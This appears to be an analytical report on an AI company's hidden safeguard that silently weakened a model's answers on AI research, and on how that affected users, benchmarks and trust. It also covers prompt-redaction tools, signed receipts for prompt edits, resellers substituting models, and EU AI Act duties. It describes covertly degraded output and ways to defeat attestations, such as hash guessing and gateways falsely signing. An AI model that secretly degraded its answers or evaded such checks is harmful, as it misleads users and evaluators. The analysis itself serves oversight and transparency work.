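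When Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible, its spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, the programs that flag requests. The visible biology safeguard was so broad at launch that it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Many of the earlier blocks had presumably stopped harmless work.

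But the harm from false positives also depends on what answer the wrongly flagged researchers get. With the visible version, they still get one from a capable model, Opus 4.8, and know which model wrote it. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, compared with 80% for Fable 5. The hidden version gave them an answer of unknown quality under Fable 5's name.

Suppose the hidden filter catches 3 requests in 10,000 and a visible one has to catch 30. The visible filter affects ten times as many requests, but the hidden one gives everyone whose work is close to the restricted subject reason to doubt the answers, including the great majority whose requests it never changed.

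The claim of "very few false positives" was also hard for Anthropic to check. Users normally help a company find such mistakes by complaining, but nobody could complain that the hidden safeguard had wrongly flagged a request, so a lack of complaints would not have shown that false positives were rare. Anthropic could have had people review a sample of flagged requests, but outsiders could not have verified the result.

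Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models and wrote the Interconnects article, asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for other subjects. Anthropic answered that a hidden safeguard could be ready sooner and flag fewer harmless requests. But Anthropic accepted broad, visible filters for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where it also expected determined attackers. Its arguments for secrecy apply equally to those subjects, so they don't explain why AI development needed a different rule.

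### What users could not find out

Ready's objection came from ordinary product work. Ready runs a small travel app and had trained some of its ranking software. If Claude gave bad advice about that software, Ready could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had taken effect. The cause matters because a confused model may need more context, an unsolvable problem should be dropped, and a restricted user should try another tool.

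Anthropic said the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work, and building a travel app is very different from developing a frontier model. Ready also misreads the estimate of 0.03% of traffic as 0.03% of developers. But Ready is right that Anthropic gave examples without defining a clear boundary, and that ordinary companies now use techniques that were once confined to AI laboratories. Someone whose work was near that boundary could not test whether the safeguard applied to a request.

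A weakened answer could also lead researchers to a false finding. Suppose a team asks Fable 5 to program two methods of training a language model. With correct code, the first method would score 70 and the second 74, but the safeguard weakens the code for the second, which then scores 68. The team wrongly concludes that the second method is worse, and others may rely on that conclusion. As with the false ages in the census files, nothing in the individual result would show that the code had been weakened.

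There is little evidence that this occurred. The hidden version lasted about two days, and the critics Goldman quotes objected to the policy without describing damaged experiments. Still, researchers who used Fable 5 for such work on those days cannot tell which answers, if any, were affected.

Users also could not appeal the hidden safeguard's decisions. Anthropic's announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* (ClaudeDevs), lists three ways to report a request flagged by mistake: a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down on the fallback in its apps, and an appeal form for API requests. All three require the user to know that a safeguard acted.

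Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led an Anthropic project to develop an AI scientist, feared the restriction would hold back the use of AI against diseases such as cancer. Making the safeguard visible does not answer either objection, because the user still doesn't get Fable 5's help. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction. Lambert wrote on 11 June that the change met a key concern but did not fully restore trust.

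### Disclosure in a document and notice in the session

Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard and published an estimate of how often the edits would occur, which was more than the Census Bureau disclosed about record swapping. A few readers noticed the disclosure, a single paragraph in 319 pages, and this led the company to change its policy within two days. If Anthropic had left the paragraph out, users might never have learned of the safeguard, because nothing in the answers revealed it.

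Disclosure of this kind lets the public argue about a policy, but users can't work out from an overall rate whether the safeguard affected a particular answer. A notice in the session lets them see this and choose another tool, report a mistake or leave the answer out of an experiment.

The document also reached few of the people who needed it. Anthropic's launch post described the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but not the one for frontier development. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) listed the same subjects on launch day. Anthropic also wrote in the post that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The hidden safeguard didn't cause a fallback, so someone who had read only the post would have taken the absence of a notice to mean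 that Fable 5 was working at full strength, even when that safeguard was active.

Even after the reversal, how clearly people are told that the safeguard has acted depends on how they reach the model. Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps name the model that answered. The API by default blocks a flagged request and returns a refusal category to the developer's software. Developers can instead choose an automatic fallback to another model, which the response records. People who use an application built on the API see this information only if its developer passes it on.

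### Which model the testers were testing

Notice also matters to organisations that evaluate models for the public. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how four of them handled Fable 5 before access stopped on 12 June. Three had to deal with the visible safeguards, and the fourth objected to a new data retention rule.

Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its general index. It counted those answers as Fable 5's, which gave Fable 5 a blended score of 64.9, the highest of any model. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals AI index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered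 the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents on long tasks, tried to separate the two models' results. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over. The evaluators had to search the logs to find these tasks, because Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch there and not in the answer. The figures need some care because the safeguards reportedly diverted about 35% of tasks, which should give a combined pass rate of about 21.0%, but the published rate is 22.0%.

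The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, did not run its verified evaluation on Fable 5. Anthropic required 30-day retention of the model's prompts and outputs, and the foundation did not want to share its private questions on those terms.

With some effort, the testers could therefore tell which tasks Opus 4.8 had answered, but not whether the hidden safeguard had weakened any of Fable 5's own answers. A weakened answer left no fallback in the logs, so it would have counted as Fable 5's unaided work. A comparison with Mythos 5 might have exposed a difference, but Anthropic had not released that model to the public.

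At 0.03% of traffic, the hidden safeguard is unlikely to have changed scores on general benchmarks. A test of AI research skills would be more likely to be affected. FrontierSWE, one of the benchmarks in Anthropic's card, has 17 very long engineering problems, including designing new optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. With so few problems, one weakened answer could noticeably change the result.

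Records of visible fallbacks let testers investigate scores that would otherwise be puzzling. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Opus 4.8 had taken over in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. If those trials had been typical, Fable 5 should have scored about 86.9% (0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7). The flagged tasks may have been harder than most for Opus 4.8, or switching models partway may have lowered the score. Anyone with the logs can check both explanations.

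### The policy in December 2026

According to the revised Fable 5 card, still the clearest account of the frontier-development safeguard, a flagged request leads to a visible fallback or a refusal with a reason. It is less clear whether Anthropic has kept the restriction for its newer models.

The summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, give biology and cybersecurity as examples of the restricted subjects and do not mention frontier model development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, also describes Fable's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. Reviewing the 5.2 system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Fable and Mythos differ primarily in those two subjects.

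Anthropic may have dropped the restriction, or it may apply it to both Fable and Mythos, in which case a comparison of the two would not mention it. Nothing in these descriptions suggests a return to hidden changes, but that is weak evidence against one, because the launch post for Fable 5 also didn't mention the hidden safeguard while it was running. Without technical proof of what happened to a request, users have to rely on Anthropic's June 2026 statement that they "should have visibility into the safeguards".

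## Making edits visible: user-chosen redaction and signed receipts

People who approve each edit before a prompt leaves their computer don't have to rely on a company's account of what happened to it. Several research tools allow this by finding personal details in a draft, suggesting a change to each one and letting the user decide.

### Letting users choose

*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chrome extension that highlights personal details in a message to ChatGPT. The user can replace each detail with a numbered placeholder or vaguer wording, or keep the original. In a request for a day's itinerary in New York, for example, the extension can change a street address to "near Central Park". When ChatGPT replies, the extension puts the original details back so that the reply reads normally. It also highlights them, and the user can hover over one to see the placeholder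 that ChatGPT received.

Twelve ChatGPT users in the United States who had privacy concerns tried the extension. Each edited a prompt of their own and one the researchers supplied. The table shows how many attempts led to an answer that satisfied the participant, and the average number of details changed in those attempts.

| Prompt | Satisfactory answers | Placeholders | Vaguer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
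| Replying to an email | 8 of 9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Analysing a table of data | 7 of 8 | 26.4 | 3.6 |
| Thanking a therapist | 9 of 9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| The participant's own prompt | 25 of 32 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Participants most often hid names, places and times, and kept what they thought was necessary for the answer. One accepted "a city in NY" in place of Yonkers because ChatGPT could still recommend places in the region. Another rejected "State Park" as a replacement for downtown Troy. But people could misjudge what mattered. One participant expected a less thorough answer after removing some health details, but found it very similar to the answer to the original prompt.

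GPT-4o also compared answers to the edited prompts with answers to the originals on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equally good and lower scores favoured the original. Content scores averaged between 2.7 and 2.9 for three of the prompts and 2.4 for the data table, which was full of placeholders. The comparison left out every attempt that a participant had found unsatisfactory, so the true loss in quality was probably larger.

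In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. Eight showed no concern for privacy in the first session. In the second, a panel held back each message that contained certain personal details and let the student remove, falsify or generalise them. Three students anonymised everything the panel flagged, five anonymised some of it and one sent it all unchanged. The tenth hardly used the chatbot.

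The students' choices often depended on the task. One kept the state and postcode in each address because the chatbot might need them to estimate travel distances. Another kept names so that the chatbot could tell two people apart. But the study was small, and because the panel always came in the second session, practice may explain some of the change.

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group could edit their transcripts freely, a second could also accept suggested redactions, and a third could not edit at all.

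| Group | People | Personal details left per message | Change after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 66 | 0.247 | None |
| Free editing | 62 | 0.259 | 2.6% more |
| Suggested redactions | 60 | 0.107 | 41.2% fewer |

People who edited freely often corrected typing errors or added to their answers, and the additions sometimes revealed more. When people were given suggestions, three-quarters of their edits inserted a placeholder and most of the rest used vaguer wording. The groups' answers did not differ significantly in relevance, clarity or specificity.

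The suggestions worked least well for people who had revealed the most. The quarter of participants who had revealed the fewest personal details started with an average of 3.5 and removed 62% of them, while the quarter who had revealed the most started with an average of 13.3 and removed 36%.

These edits also came too late to hide anything from OpenAI, whose models had already conducted the interviews and searched the transcripts for personal details. The editing only limited what the researchers received. Someone using a similar tool to protect a live prompt would have to choose what to redact before getting an answer, and might be less patient.

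### Trusting the detector too much

A tool that asks for approval can still leave people unaware of what it missed. Zhou and colleagues tested their extension with GPT-4o and with Llama 3 8B, which can run on a good laptop. On a separate set of labelled texts, GPT-4o found 88% of the personal details and Llama found 63%. Participants removed an average of 8.0 details per satisfactory attempt with GPT-4o and 4.1 with Llama, but did not rate the two versions significantly differently. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a real difference in opinion, but the result makes sense because they had no full list of details to check the suggestions against.

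Nezhad and colleagues deliberately made their panel ignore health and financial details, and included a note at the bottom saying that it might not catch everything. Only one of the ten students looked for details that the panel had not flagged. Four others noticed some, such as a bank account number, or realised that there might be more, but did nothing. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who edited freely felt about as much control over their privacy as people who were given suggestions, although the free editors' transcripts contained more than twice as many personal details.

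Wrong advice may be worse than no advice. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people decide which personal documents to share with a website. When the assistant showed wrong information, its users made more mistakes than people without an assistant in all eight versions tested, although the difference was statistically significant in only three.

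Showing the edits at least gives people a chance to notice what a detector missed. Participants in the Rescriber study realised that one version had overlooked something when the other flagged it. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing users the results of several detectors, so that they can spot omissions where the detectors disagree.

No published study appears to compare silent redaction with the same redaction disclosed. The experiments above varied who made the edits, or whether there were any, so they can't isolate the effect of telling people about an edit. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could replace Porto and Lyon with Leeds and Bristol in everyone's prompt, tell half the participants about the change, and count how many in each group rejected the wrong distance. They could also include prompts where the edit did no harm, to find out whether a notice makes people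 reject good answers too.

### When somebody else controls the edit

An extension on the user's computer can't show what happens to a prompt after it leaves that computer. An employer's gateway may edit the prompt again, and a company that resells access to a model may change the prompt, the model or both.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited resellers of this kind. They found 17 unofficial services that claimed to give access to well-known models, and 187 research papers whose code used them. They then tested eight models on each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. (An endpoint is an address to which software sends its requests.)

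One test identified models by their characteristic answers to a fixed set of questions. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed because their answers matched a different model from the one being sold. Two services that sold GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Two endpoints sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash gave answers resembling those of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not every failure was a downgrade. In a trial with known models, the test was correct 96% of the time.

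All three services appeared to supply the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but through them the model scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 83.8% through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. They can't rule out other causes, such as shortening or rewriting long prompts, because outside testers see only the answers. A customer of these services would have the same difficulty finding out whether someone had edited a prompt.

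### A signed record of each change

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites this audit as a reason to have the companies that handle a request sign a record of what they did. It proposes an addition to existing model interfaces that leaves the request and answer in their usual format and attaches an attestation, a signed statement that links the two.

The attestation identifies each text by its hash, a code computed from the text with the standard SHA-256 formula. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can turn the code back into the text, but someone who guesses the text can check the guess by computing its code and comparing the two.

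Guan calls the hash of a request its request commitment. In slightly simplified form, it is

c = SHA-256(label ‖ R, B, N),

where R is the request, B records which parts of it the commitment covers, N is an optional random number chosen by the user's software, and ‖ means joining the pieces together. The software first puts everything into a standard layout, so that extra spaces or a different order of fields do not change the result. An output commitment does the same for the answer.

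The user's software chooses B from three binding modes.

| Mode | What the commitment covers | A reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole request | To detect any change |
| Exclude | Everything except the fields it names | To let a gateway add a tracking number |
| Include | Only the fields it names, and which of them were absent | To detect a gateway that adds a list of tools to a request that had none |

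To detect redaction, the mode has to cover the field that contains the conversation. If the software excludes that field, a gateway can rewrite the user's question without changing the commitment. The modes also work only on whole fields. In the widely used chat format that Guan takes as a model, the conversation is a single field, so users can't tell from a changed commitment whether a gateway masked a name or added a company policy at the top.

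### One request with its receipts

Suppose a user asks "How far is Porto from Lyon?" through a company gateway that replaces city names with placeholders and later restores them. The codes below are made up and shortened from the real length of 64 characters.

| Stage | Text | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "How far is Porto from Lyon?" | 7c1e… |
| The request after masking | "How far is CITY_1 from CITY_2?" | b490… |
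| The model's answer | "I can't tell without knowing which cities CITY_1 and CITY_2 are." | 3f08… |
| The answer after restoration | "I can't tell without knowing which cities Porto and Lyon are." | e652… |

The gateway signs a receipt for the masking. The receipt lists the gateway's name, the commitment before the change (7c1e…) and the commitment after it (b490…). It can also include a short label for the rule applied, such as "mask-places/v1". The provider signs the model's original answer, 3f08…, and the gateway signs a second receipt for changing it to e652…. The gateway then attaches all of this to the reply.

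The user's software can compute 7c1e… from its copy of the question and e652… from the answer it received. It checks the signatures and confirms that each receipt starts from the commitment where the previous one ended. If everything matches, the user knows that the gateway declared a change to the question and another to the answer.

The user does not know whether either change was sensible. If the gateway had sent "How far is Leeds from Bristol?", the receipt would contain a different code in place of b490… and could otherwise look identical. The codes also don't show how large a change was, because correcting a comma and deleting half the question would each produce an unrelated code.

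The receipt would be much more useful if the gateway also gave the user the edited request. The user's software could then compute that request's commitment and compare it with b490…. A match would prove that the text on the screen was what the gateway had declared. AEX does not require gateways to provide the edited request.

The signatures could also weaken the redaction. In Guan's examples, the provider signs the commitments to both the original and the edited request, and it needs the random number N to compute the commitment to the edited one. The provider could then try pairs of cities in "How far is CITY_1 from CITY_2?" and compare each result with 7c1e…. For 10,000 cities there are about 100 million ordered pairs, so a computer testing a million a second would find Porto and Lyon in under two minutes. Guan recommends the random number to protect against guessing by outsiders, but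 it doesn't protect against a provider that knows it. A separate secret for the original request would help, but AEX requires the same number for both commitments.

### What AEX cannot prove

The user's software can mark the attestation as required. A service that follows AEX's rules will then return an error if it can't supply one, instead of quietly answering without it. A service that doesn't support AEX may ignore the setting, so the user's software also has to reject any answer that arrives without an attestation.

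A dishonest gateway can defeat the system if it is the only signer. It can send the provider an altered question and sign a receipt declaring that it changed nothing. The provider could expose this by signing a commitment to the text it received, but the user would then have to trust the provider. The attestation doesn't prove which model ran or that the provider added no hidden instructions. It also would not have revealed that Claude Fable 5's original safeguard weakened answers if Anthropic had done this by changing the model's internal calculations.

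Restoration also causes a problem when an answer appears word by word. AEX can verify parts of a streamed answer as they arrive only if nobody has altered it. If a gateway restores names along the way, the user's software cannot verify anything until the answer ends, and by then the user may have read most of it.

Guan has built only a prototype, which runs on one computer with a simulated provider. In 100 test runs covering five situations, every attestation passed. Checking one typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to prevent its use. Persuading providers and gateways to sign anything will be harder, and the resellers in the audit have the least reason to agree. But if official providers signed their answers, customers could become suspicious of a reseller that could not pass on the signature.

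### What a notice should show

A receipt is mainly useful to software and auditors. Most users would need a notice in words, and designers can choose from several kinds.

| Notice | Example | What the user can correct | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General policy | "This assistant may replace personal details." | Little, because any answer might be affected | That redaction is in use |
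| Flag | "The assistant edited this prompt." | They can distrust or check this answer | That the prompt contained something sensitive |
| Count | "The assistant replaced two places." | They can work out which details were probably involved | How many details of each type the detector found |
| Marked-up prompt | "How far is ~~Porto~~ Leeds from ~~Lyon~~ Bristol?" | They can reverse a harmful edit or remove a name that the detector missed | The original details, to anyone who sees the screen or a saved copy |

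The general policy is the easiest to provide and probably the least effective. The panel that Nezhad and colleagues tested gave a more specific warning, and only one student in ten acted on it. A flag is much better because it shows users which answers need checking. With a count, a user who typed three names and reads "two names replaced" can tell that the detector missed one, but not which.

Only the marked-up prompt lets the user judge whether an edit mattered. It also shows whether the software used placeholders or false values. A user who typed the prompt already knows its details, but the software should still keep them only in memory, as LLM-Redactor does with its table.

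Agents need more care, because their prompts can contain records the user never typed. If an agent searches a staff database, a marked-up prompt could show the user a colleague's salary that the software had rightly masked. The notice should instead show the type of detail and where it was, such as "salary removed from the staff record", and give the original only to people who already have access to it.

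Detailed notices can also help people get around a filter. An employee who wants to send customer data to an outside model could try different spellings until nothing is marked. Anthropic made a similar argument for hiding its Fable 5 safeguard. That argument is weaker here because most redaction is meant to protect users and the people they write about, and an employee determined to leak data can usually find an easier way.

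Showing users how their prompt was edited doesn't have to interrupt them. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants disliked having to stop and review each message because it broke the habit of typing and pressing enter. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compared three designs for software that helps people manage their medicines. Its 32 participants rated transparency at 4.25 on average when the software asked for confirmation, 4.00 when it acted automatically and let them undo the action, and 3.22 when it was fully automatic. The small gap between the first two suggests that redaction software could edit the prompt straight away, show what it had changed and offer to undo it.

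A user can undo a redaction by restoring Porto and asking again, but can't recall a name that has already gone to the provider. Software could therefore ask the user first only when it is unsure whether to hide something sensitive. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) offers some support for asking selectively. Its participants reported more trust and less concern about privacy with agents whose autonomy depended on the risk than with agents that had none, while full autonomy made no significant difference.

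### What EU law requires

The transparency and human oversight duties most relevant to redaction in the EU's AI Act do not apply yet. They cover only high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides which emergency patients to treat first. The Act divides them between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work.

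| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | A system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, with instructions that explain its limitations |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | People overseeing the system can understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its output correctly and override it |
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Competent people to oversee it, and relevant, sufficiently representative input data where the deployer controls that data |
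| 50 | Providers and deployers of certain systems, high-risk or not | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and marking or labelling certain AI-generated content |

Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments now in force postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and emergency triage, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, including many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

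Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendments left most of Article 50 on its original schedule. The duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Neither duty covers edits to a prompt. A chatbot could state clearly that it is an AI and still answer a question about Leeds and Bristol when the user had asked about Porto and Lyon.

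None of the four articles mentions redaction, but the high-risk rules could require some disclosure once they apply. Suppose a hospital's gateway changes a patient's age from 93 to 90 before an emergency triage system assesses the case. The hospital controls that input, so under Article 26 it would have to ensure that the altered data still suited the purpose. Under Article 14, the nurse overseeing the system should be able to interpret its output correctly, which would be difficult without knowing that the age was false. If the redaction were part of the triage product, its provider would have good reason to describe it in the instructions that Article 13 requires.

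Regulators and courts have not yet tested this reading. It would exclude most everyday uses of redaction, because an office assistant that answers travel questions or drafts emails is not normally a high-risk system.
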